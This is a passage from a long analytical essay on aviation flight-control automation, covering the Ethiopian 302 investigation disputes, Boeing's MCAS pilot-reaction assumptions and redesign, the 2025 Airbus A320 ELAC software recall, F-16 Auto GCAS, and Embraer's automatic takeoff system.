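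They disagreed with the EAIB partly about why the vane had failed. The EAIB pointed to earlier electrical and flight control faults on the aircraft. Within three weeks of delivery, pilots had reported erratic altitude and vertical speed readings, and an unexpected roll with the autopilot on. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit shut itself down. The EAIB wrote that a bird strike could not explain any of these problems. The NTSB found that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and complained that the EAIB had omitted the evidence for this.

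The recorded data favour the NTSB's explanation. The vane worked normally until the aircraft was in the air, then its reading jumped by some 60 degrees in about a second, and the anti-icing warning followed almost immediately. Losing the vane would explain both the false reading and the failed heater. An electrical fault could also affect both, so the sequence is not proof. But the earlier electrical faults involved other equipment or had not come back after repair, and they do not rule out a bird strike.

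The NTSB's larger disagreement with the EAIB was about the pilots. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. It also called the EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

The BEA was more concerned with what happened before MCAS activated. In the passage quoted in AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, it writes that the pilots neither discussed nor diagnosed the problem. AirlineRatings also links the high speed that made the controls so heavy to thrust that the pilots had not reduced. The flight recorder data support this criticism. Before MCAS activated, the captain tried three times within half a minute to engage an autopilot that depended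 on the same false data, then called for the flaps to be retracted.

"Unrecoverable" is too strong a word for the first MCAS activation but fits the last one better. The Lion Air crew from Denpasar recovered from the same kind of fault, and the captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS 21 times. By the time of the last activation, two pilots pulling together could barely hold the nose level.

The NTSB's claim is easier to defend about the aircraft than about crews. If the pilots had reduced thrust and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches, they would very probably have survived. But they had to think of both steps within 38 seconds of the first activation, with false warnings sounding and without having practised it. They did use the cutout switches, as the industry had emphasised after the first crash, but that was not enough on its own.

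AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* notes that the errors the NTSB listed all seemed to shift blame towards Boeing and away from Ethiopian Airlines, its pilots and the airport authority. Ethiopia's government owns the airline and ran the investigation. The NTSB also had interests at stake, since the aircraft was American and an American regulator had certified it. France's BEA sided with the NTSB on the crew. Its position carries more weight because France had not built the aircraft, although Boeing's main competitor has its headquarters there.

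## How fast pilots were assumed to react, and how the 737 MAX was changed

Whether the pilots of Ethiopian 302 should have saved their aircraft depends on how quickly one expects a crew to understand a fault and act on it. When Boeing decided years before the crash how reliable MCAS needed to be, it assumed that a crew would do this in about four seconds.

### Where the four seconds came from

The assumed reaction time comes from FAA instructions for test pilots. When they check how an aircraft behaves after an autopilot or flight control failure, they wait before correcting it, to imitate a pilot who is not expecting trouble. They usually allow one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

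After the crashes, the FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities to join the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined its certification of the MAX. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), links the three seconds to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel found no studies to support either figure. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they didn't have to show that one second was long enough.

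Manufacturers had also used a waiting time meant for test flights to predict how quickly airline pilots would react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and the reasoning was that a pilot could easily overcome that much movement.

The pilot's reaction time hardly mattered for a single activation of the first version of MCAS. That version applied at most 0.6 degrees of trim, which took just over two seconds, less time than the pilot was expected to need to react. After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a full movement took about nine seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds then had 1.1 degrees of unwanted trim to correct, and one who took ten seconds had the full 2.5.

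Research already suggested that four seconds was too short. The panel cites FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Test pilots are a poor guide to how quickly other pilots will react, because they know which failure is coming and what to do about it.

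### How the assumption set the hazard rating

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed flight control failures on any of its models:

- They readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They do not need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
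- They act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming.
- They follow the procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA's flight-test guide said that high control forces after a failure could be treated as brief, because the pilot would trim them away at once.

Boeing tested the MCAS hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack (AOA) reading that might cause the movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings that airspeed or altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause.

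Boeing rated the hazard as "major" in the normal flight envelope, which allowed MCAS to depend on one vane. It rated the hazard higher, as "hazardous", in a wider envelope that airliners seldom enter. A hazardous failure may happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. Boeing met that limit by multiplying MCAS's failure rate by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the wider envelope at the time.

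By this calculation, MCAS could fail once every 10,000 hours and still pass. This limit is looser than the one for a major failure, so the higher rating made no practical difference. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

### A ten-second reaction in Boeing's simulator

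By 2012 Boeing had evidence that pilots could react more slowly than it assumed. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds that year to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". In an email on 1 November 2012, one Boeing employee told another that "the reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020).

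CBS News reports that the slow response appeared in six internal Boeing documents over several years. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about it. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee accepted that no rule required Boeing to tell them, but called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable".

Boeing eventually decided that pilots could react in four seconds or less, which helped to justify the "major" rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A safety assessment has to allow for slow pilots as well as typical ones, although one slow response doesn't show how long most pilots would take. The slow response came from a professional test pilot in a simulator, more than three years before Boeing quadrupled the movement.

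It is less clear how well Boeing reassessed the hazard after that increase. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments, while the company told the NTSB that its pilots had flown the larger movement in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Both accounts may be true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its formal safety analysis as MCAS changed.

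The three flights with a faulty vane are the best available test of the assumption. According to the NTSB, the first MCAS movement lasted nine or ten seconds on each flight, and the crew trimmed against it only afterwards. Three crews are a small sample, but none came close to trimming within four seconds. The pilots pulled on the column to hold the nose up, as Boeing had expected, but they did not immediately trim away the force.

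After the first crash, the FAA reasoned that because the three pilots on the flight from Denpasar had succeeded, an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the failure and use the existing procedure.

### Three reviews and the replies

The NTSB largely blamed the number of alerts for the difference between how pilots were assumed to react and how they did react, since the pilots had no indication of which problem to deal with first. Research on emergencies suggests that competing alerts narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response. The board compared the alerts with the unhelpful messages on Air France 447.

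The board made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert pilots were likely to face, and to have other manufacturers do the same wherever their safety case relied on pilots responding promptly. It also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already described the methods for predicting human error as unsatisfactory in 2002.

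The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the FAA had missed the problem and found that the agency knew about MCAS, but the information had reached separate groups in fragments. MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the column felt instead of to trim the aircraft. The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. The FAA board responsible for training did not fully understand MCAS either, because the pilots' draft operating manual no longer mentioned it.

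The panel wanted the FAA to base pilsots' recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise. Manufacturers would have to justify the times they used for each failure, considering all the alerts that came with it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations themselves were inadequate. That seems fair on pilot response, because the weak assumption was in the FAA's own guidance, but it doesn't excuse Boeing for not disclosing the ten-second test.

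The FAA first replied that it would review the NTSB's recommendations while it evaluated changes to the MAX, and Boeing said it would work with the FAA, the Daily Herald reported. Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond had been wrong, according to CBS News. By November 2020, the FAA had considered the alerts when it reviewed the MAX's safety analysis, but it was still planning how to examine other airliners.

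### The redesign of 2020

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return to service in November 2020. It required that the new design not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure to keep the aircraft safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The design therefore could not rely on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

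| Change | How it works | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if the two vanes differ by more than 5.5° for a set time | One broken, bent or badly calibrated vane |
| One activation per event | MCAS moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5° in total, and cannot start again until the AOA has fallen | A false high reading that persists |
| Limit on total movement | MCAS switches off while the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone | Repeated activations |
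| Cross-checked computers | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them | A fault inside one computer |

The sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS off in both accidents, because the vanes' readings differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 on Ethiopian 302. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees because two working vanes on opposite sides of the nose can briefly give different readings in flight.

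With only two vanes, the computer cannot identify the faulty one, so it stops using both. Boeing could accept this because the MAX can fly safely without MCAS, as FAA flight tests confirmed. Switching off is a worse solution for a function the crew may urgently need, such as a stall warning.

For errors below 5.5 degrees, the computer takes the median of the two current vane readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 4 degrees and the vanes now read 4 and 9, the result stays at 4. It rises only when both readings are above it, so one vane that reads slightly high cannot trigger MCAS by itself. That vane can delay the end of a genuine activation, though, because the result falls only when both readings are below it.

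MCAS can still run on a single vane in one case, when an air data unit detects a dead circuit in the other vane's sensor. Pilots see a light indicating the failure when they run their checks before descent. The Lion Air aircraft's original sensor had such a broken circuit. The FAA accepted the arrangement because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. A second failure could cause only one MCAS activation.

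Under the new logic, MCAS pauses when the pilot trims against it. When the pilot releases the switches, MCAS may continue, but only for what remains of its original 2.5 degrees, so brief corrections no longer worsen the situation. MCAS also activates only if the AOA reading rises from low to high after the flaps are up and while the pilot is flying by hand. On Ethiopian 302, the reading jumped before the crew retracted the flaps, and it stayed high, so it would never have met this condition.

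Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS, but Boeing limited how far the stabilizer can move. The computer records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabilizer then moves too far from that position, the computer switches off both MCAS and speed trim, an older function that adjusts the stabilizer as the speed changes. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot, or five minutes of flying by hand at a low AOA. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect an aircraft to reach this limit. If one did, a pilot who knew nothing about MCAS could keep the aircraft level just by holding the column back.

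The check between computers addresses a fault found during the review. A processor failure could make a computer send false trim commands, and the pilots would have had to respond in time. Now, when one computer detects that the other's commands have differed from its own calculation for a total of one second, it takes over and blocks them. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in that time. Both computers use the same sensor data for this comparison, so the check cannot catch a false sensor reading. Airlines may no longer fly the MAX with one of the two computers out of service.

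Boeing also made the "AOA DISAGREE" alert work on every MAX, rerouted some of the stabilizer's wiring and revised the emergency checklists. The runaway stabilizer procedure now covers movement that stops and starts. Its memorised steps include controlling speed with the thrust levers and using the electric trim to reduce the force on the column, the two steps that could have saved Ethiopian 302.

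An FAA board had concluded that pilots needed no simulator training for an early version of the new software. For the final version, the FAA required a simulator session that included a false AOA reading at takeoff and trimming by hand. The agency also observed four airline crews responding to simulated failures, including a vane breaking off during takeoff. These pilots therefore faced the alerts that Boeing's original tests had left out. Four crews are too few to show how slowly some pilots might react, but the new design depends much less on pilots reacting quickly.

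### A stick shaker that pilots could not silence

A faulty vane on the redesigned MAX still starts the stick shaker on its side of the cockpit and distorts the speed and altitude shown on that side. The shaker can continue for the whole flight, as it did on the flight from Denpasar. European and Canadian regulators wanted pilots to be able to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker.

The FAA had six pilots try to silence the stick shaker in simulators by pulling its circuit breaker, and they flew 42 test cases. All six eventually pulled the breaker, but not while keeping their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened and their attention on flying. One had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the shaker but created other hazards that were hard to notice.

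The FAA refused to add a step to the US checklist for pulling the stick shaker's circuit breaker. It had rated a false stick shaker as "major", so the rules did not require a way to silence it. The rules would have required one for a "hazardous" rating. An independent technical board found no objective evidence for the higher rating, and earlier 737s had survived similar failures. EASA and Transport Canada nevertheless allowed crews to pull the breaker.

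The FAA's tests are a good argument against that particular breaker. They say little against a switch within easy reach, which Congress later required.

### A third, calculated angle

EASA also pressed Boeing for a third source of AOA data. Boeing's solution is to calculate a third value using what the FAA calls a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system".

A computer can estimate AOA without a vane by comparing the angles of the nose and the flight path, as pilots do. If the estimate is 3 degrees while one vane shows 3 and the other 24, the computer can reject the second vane and keep using the first.

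The estimate is less precise than a good vane because it doesn't account for vertical air movement. At 250 knots, air rising at 5 metres per second changes the true AOA by about 2 degrees. That error hardly matters when the vane readings differ by 20 degrees. The method also gives some protection if both vanes fail together. But it needs a reliable measurement of the flight path, which depends partly on airspeed, so the calculated angle isn't fully independent of the other air data.

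### New law and the last MAX models

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews use their aircraft. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail.

The act set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The deadline threatened the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the aircraft, which were still awaiting approval. According to the aviation analysts CAPA, Congress planned to lift the deadline and instead require airlines to modify their existing MAX aircraft. It did so in a December 2022 amendment.

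Rules on pilot response changed more slowly. In 2001, an industry committee proposed a revision of the FAA's system safety rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later urged the FAA to speed up that revision, and the FAA finished it in 2024. The FAA's new guidance still lets manufacturers assume in many cases that the crew will respond as expected. This is weaker than the review panel's proposal that manufacturers justify a reaction time for every failure.

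The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Haynes (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, notes that all four MAX models now have FAA approval. Boeing has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, and the Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first aircraft in 2027, according to Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

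The MAX 10 has the enhanced AOA system, and its certification triggered two deadlines for the rest of the family, which the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the calculated AOA, or an equivalent, and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, no MAX may fly under US rules without both. Until then, a MAX 8 in US service may still have only two AOA vanes to compare and a stick shaker that its pilots cannot easily silence.

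## The A320 recall of November 2025: a fault in the flight control computer

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched nose-down for a few seconds, injuring 22 people. The suspected fault was in a flight control computer itself, whereas in most of the earlier cases the computers worked as designed but received false sensor data. Four weeks after the incident, Airbus and the regulators told airlines to remove the computer's newest software from about 6,000 aircraft before those aircraft carried passengers again.

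### Four or five seconds in smooth air

The aircraft was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard. According to NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the US investigators' records, it was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the upset lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot, which stayed on throughout, corrected it.

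A sudden drop of 100 feet can injure anyone who isn't strapped in. For example, an aircraft that spent 1.4 seconds at 0 g and then recovered at 1.5 g would lose about 100 feet in just over four seconds. People standing in the cabin would lose their footing, then come down weighing 1.5 times as much as usual.

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which turn commands from the sidesticks or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, with ELAC 1 as its backup. Each computer has one channel that commands the surfaces and another that checks the first. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2. The airline's engineers used flight recorder data to identify that computer as the cause and replaced it.

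### How a particle changes a number

Airbus suspected a single-event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a stored bit. Most such particles in the atmosphere are neutrons created by cosmic rays, and they are far more common at cruising altitude than on the ground.

The effect depends on which bit flips. For example, 5 is written as 00000101 in eight bits. Flipping the last bit turns it into 4, and flipping the bit worth 64 turns it into 69. In the usual format for negative numbers, flipping the first bit turns it into −123. The chip is undamaged and works normally once the software writes a correct value, so a flip may leave no evidence.

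Satellites often carry radiation-hardened chips, but these are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary chips, and airliners don't use them. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), the software safety engineer Dewi Daniels describes the defences airliners use instead.

| Defence | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Extra bits record whether overlapping groups of data bits contain an odd or even number of 1s; the pattern of failed checks shows which bit flipped | Flips inside the processor |
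| Voting | Three channels do the same calculation and the majority prevails | A function that only one channel calculates |
| Duplicate variables | The software keeps a second copy of a value with every bit inverted, and checks that the two still match | Which of the two copies is right |
| Triple copies | Two copies that agree restore the third | Values the programmers did not triplicate |

Daniels helped write the software for the A380's landing gear in the early 2000s. That system already had several redundant channels, but EASA also required protection in the software, so the team kept three copies of every critical value.

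Industry guidance also recommends simple programming habits, such as not testing whether two numbers are exactly equal. If a loop is meant to stop when its counter equals 10, and a bit flip changes the counter from 9 to 73, the loop runs past its intended end, whereas a loop written to stop at 10 or more would stop at once.

### How new software could weaken the defences

The JetBlue aircraft had the newest ELAC software, L104. Airbus developed it to make loss of control less likely, as part of its programme to keep more protections working after failures. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes a new limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law with the flaps retracted. The limit delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back, as the pilot of Air France 447 did. L104 also kept the envelope protections working if both flight augmentation computers failed.

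Software cannot stop a particle from hitting a chip, so engineers were puzzled that an update could make the aircraft more vulnerable. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a thread on a system safety mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin wrote that he could see an update doing this only by removing protective code. In the same thread, Pont (2025) wondered whether the larger program had left too little memory for duplicate variables, especially in older computers, but he called this pure speculation.

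Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its programmers did not protect enough of its data, for example by storing three copies. He says this is a guess. It would resolve Ladkin's puzzle, because the old data could be as well protected as before while a flipped bit in the new data could still affect the elevator.

This guess is incomplete because the new pitch limit works only in alternate law, and no published account mentions the JetBlue aircraft leaving normal law. If the new function was responsible, its data must have affected the elevator in normal law too. Daniels doesn't say which function he means.

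It is also unclear who wrote the code. Thales makes the computer, but according to a message that Daniels (2025) answered in the thread, the company told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software used by the function in question.

### Radiation or a switchover

Airbus (2025) said on 28 November that its analysis of the event showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, as AeroInside quotes it, described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC hardware running L104.

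The authorities have been more cautious. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's account attributes the concern about the software's design to a preliminary assessment by Airbus.

According to the BEA's notice, which relies on preliminary US data, the upset probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. This is compatible with Airbus's explanation, since a flipped bit could have made ELAC 2 send a false command until its checking channel shut it down and ELAC 1 took over. But the handover itself could also have moved the elevator. In that case, any fault that triggered a handover might cause the same upset, even without radiation.

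The solar part of Airbus's explanation has the least public support. Airbus's statement included no radiation measurement for that time and place, and cosmic rays from outside the solar system can flip bits even when the sun is quiet. Airbus has better grounds for its narrower claim that L104 was more vulnerable than the version before it, since it disrupted most of its A320 customers because of that finding, though it has not published the analysis.

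Investigators also removed components other than the ELACs for testing, and the German accident investigation bureau joined the inquiry with the avionics maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as its adviser. The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026. The final report may not identify the trigger, because a flipped bit may leave no evidence.

Passengers have sued Airbus, according to AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch*. Their claims are allegations, and the article is not reliable, since it wrongly says 158 people were on the flight.

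### The weekend recall

Airbus sent its alert on Friday 28 November 2025, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. The agencies warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, except that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

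The fix was a small job for most aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that it took three hours and $255 in labour per aircraft, and that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these models needed it. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that the recall affected about 60% of the A320-family aircraft in service. About 1,000 of the oldest aircraft needed different hardware, which would take longer.

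By the next morning American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix, and easyJet had finished. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights. The Colombian airline Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. On 1 December Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change. Either airlines had replaced the hardware on about 900 aircraft over a weekend, or the estimate of 1,000 was too high.

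A rough calculation supports the urgency of the recall. Airbus listed L104 as new in early 2024, and airlines installed it gradually. If their aircraft flew 10 to 20 million hours with it, one upset implies a rate of between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is 50 to 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The JetBlue upset was far from catastrophic, and a single event is a poor basis for a rate. But at that rate, 6,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have had another one or two upsets a year, and nobody could be sure they would be as mild.

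### One release, thousands of aircraft

Ice or a bird usually disables the sensors of one aircraft at a time, but a software release can put the same flaw into thousands of aircraft. The release goes into both ELACs, so the backup has the flaw too. If a particle triggered the fault on the JetBlue flight, the backup could still help, because a single particle would have hit only one of the two computers.

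Trying L104 on a few aircraft first would probably not have revealed the problem. At the rates above, 100 aircraft flying a combined 300,000 hours a year would have had one upset every 33 to 67 years. Engineers have to find a flaw this rare by analysis or by corrupting data in a test computer.

Software updates also deliver repairs to the fleet. Regulators had already ordered several changes to the ELAC software. For example, version L97+ added monitoring for blocked angle-of-attack vanes, according to a 2016 proposal published by the US Department of Transportation. A fleet that had refused every update would still have the weakness that affected Lufthansa 1829.

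Airlines could remove L104 quickly because a proven older version was available, but they lost the protections L104 had added. Airbus's position on these protections is unclear. Its *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) no longer lists L104, while its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) still promotes the pitch limit in alternate law and reports that 20% of the A320 fleet has it. That figure may predate the recall. EASA's July 2026 directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allows later versions that Airbus approves, but does not name a successor.

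Some airlines protect themselves by delaying software updates until others have found the faults, but they go without the fixes in the meantime. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that bugs led US airlines to avoid updating the 737 Max's flight management software, which handles navigation and performance. The FAA is investigating one fault that could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

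### What the pilots could have done

The JetBlue pilots could have done almost nothing during the upset. It lasted about four seconds, the time Boeing had allowed for crews to respond to MCAS, and by then the autopilot was already correcting the flight path. The autopilot runs in separate computers, so it could respond even though an ELAC had failed. Pulling hard on the sidestick at that point would have disconnected the autopilot and might have made the recovery rougher for the people in the cabin.

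More authority would not have helped the pilots either. On an A320, signals from the sidestick and the autopilot normally reach the elevators through the same computers, the ELACs. Replacing the hard limits with soft ones would not correct an ELAC that sends the wrong command to the elevators. The load factor limit may not help in that case, because the ELACs enforce it by restricting their own commands.

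A pilot can switch off an ELAC with a button on the overhead panel, but must first work out that it is faulty. If the BEA's notice is right, the automatic switchover acted before the pilots did. In the regulators' worst case, the elevator could overload the aircraft's structure before a pilot recognised the problem, and only the checking channel and the second computer could act fast enough to prevent it.

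The crew had more influence once the aircraft was level again. They had injured people aboard and could not know whether the fault would return, so diverting to Tampa was the sensible choice.

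## Systems that take control first: fighter ground-collision avoidance and automatic takeoff

An Airbus's hard limits restrict what the pilot commands, but the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls and flies the recovery itself when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS since late 2014. In November 2026 Brazil certified a milder system of this kind for an airliner, the Embraer E195-E2, whose computers can now raise the nose at takeoff.

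### Recovering without the pilot

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited on the company's page *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots are distracted or disoriented, and others pass out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain.

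*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total time a pilot is incapacitated after such a blackout at 28 seconds. In that time, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) would lose 5,000 metres of altitude. A ground proximity warning like an airliner's would not help, because it relies on the pilot to pull up.

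Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It reads the height of the terrain around that path from a stored digital map.
3. If the path clears the terrain by more than a set buffer, it does nothing.
4. If any further delay would take the path into the buffer, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

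The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because fighter pilots make many deliberate dives for every one that would end in a crash. If the system kept interrupting them, they would soon switch it off and lose its protection.

According to Altunkaya and Özkol, "do no harm" means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the structure or send the aircraft out of control, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

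### Why the computer waits

Engineers call an intervention a nuisance if it is unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. According to Altunkaya and Özkol, researchers agree that a recovery must be both late and aggressive to avoid being a nuisance. At least one control command has to reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft is closest to the ground, and the smallest gap between aircraft and terrain has to equal the buffer, because a larger gap means the computer acted too early.

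The 45-degree dive shows how little time this leaves. If the aircraft pulls *n* g at a steady speed *v* with its wings level, it loses

(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

metres of height, where γ is the dive angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g that is about 450 metres. With a buffer of 50 metres, chosen here for illustration, the pull should begin at 500.

| Start of the 5 g pull | Height at that moment | Lowest point |
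|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds early | 850 m | 400 m |
| 1 second early | 680 m | 230 m |
| Last moment | 500 m | 50 m |
| 0.3 seconds late | 450 m | The ground |

A pilot who meant to level off at 150 metres would start the same pull at 600. A computer that acted one second early would take over before the pilot started to pull, even though the dive was under control. One that waited until 500 metres would never interfere with that pilot.

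A gentler recovery would cause more conflict with pilots. At 4 g the aircraft would lose about 590 metres, so the computer would have to start the recovery 0.8 seconds sooner. Pilots who knew they could have pulled harder would think the intervention unnecessary.

Waiting leaves no time to correct a mistake. In this example, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up the whole buffer. If the aircraft is banked or upside down, it loses roughly another 180 metres for each second it spends rolling level. The calculation also depends on knowing the aircraft's position. Over a 45-degree slope, a position error of 100 metres makes the estimated ground height wrong by 100 metres, twice the buffer. Designers can enlarge the buffer to cover such errors, but then the system will interrupt more pilots who don't need it.

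### Overrides, saves and false activations

F-16 pilots can override Auto GCAS, so they formally have the final say. But a pilot who cancels a necessary last-moment recovery will probably hit the ground. The override is useful mainly when the system activates even though the aircraft has height to spare.

A false activation of Auto GCAS is also less dangerous than one of MCAS, because it takes the aircraft away from the ground. It could still do harm in close formation or in combat.

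According to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 fighter's version first prompts the pilot when it detects an imminent impact, takes over if the pilot does not respond, and then returns control.

In one rescue, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin, the system began rolling the diving F-16 upright. The student came round during the recovery and pulled harder, adding to the computer's input until the recovery was complete.

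The company credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots but does not date the total. A sponsored article in Defense One, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead of Schedule* (2020), gave nine aircraft and 10 pilots. The company's total already exceeds one forecast, cited by Altunkaya and Özkol, that the system would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the rest of the F-16's service life.

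These totals count only successes, not false activations or any crashes the system failed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, written when the system had saved four pilots, mentions that an Air Force test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service, but not what the problems were. The evidence that Auto GCAS saves pilots is therefore much better than the evidence on how often it interferes with their flying.

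Other air forces seem convinced too. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornet fighters and their electronic-warfare version, the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, in the newspaper Maariv, reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to put it on F-16s.

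### Automatic takeoff on the Embraer E195-E2

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but until now pilots have raised the nose by hand at takeoff, a movement called rotation. At the Farnborough air show in July 2024, Embraer presented the Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System, which automates rotation. The company now calls it the Embraer Auto Takeoff System (Daleo, 2026, *Brazil Certifies Embraer's Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2*). It consists mainly of new software for the aircraft's fly-by-wire controls.

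The crew selects automatic takeoff on a cockpit display, according to Dron's *Embraer Details E-Jet Auto Take-Off System* (2024). The function engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the takeoff position. Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff* describes how the computer and the pilots then divide the work.
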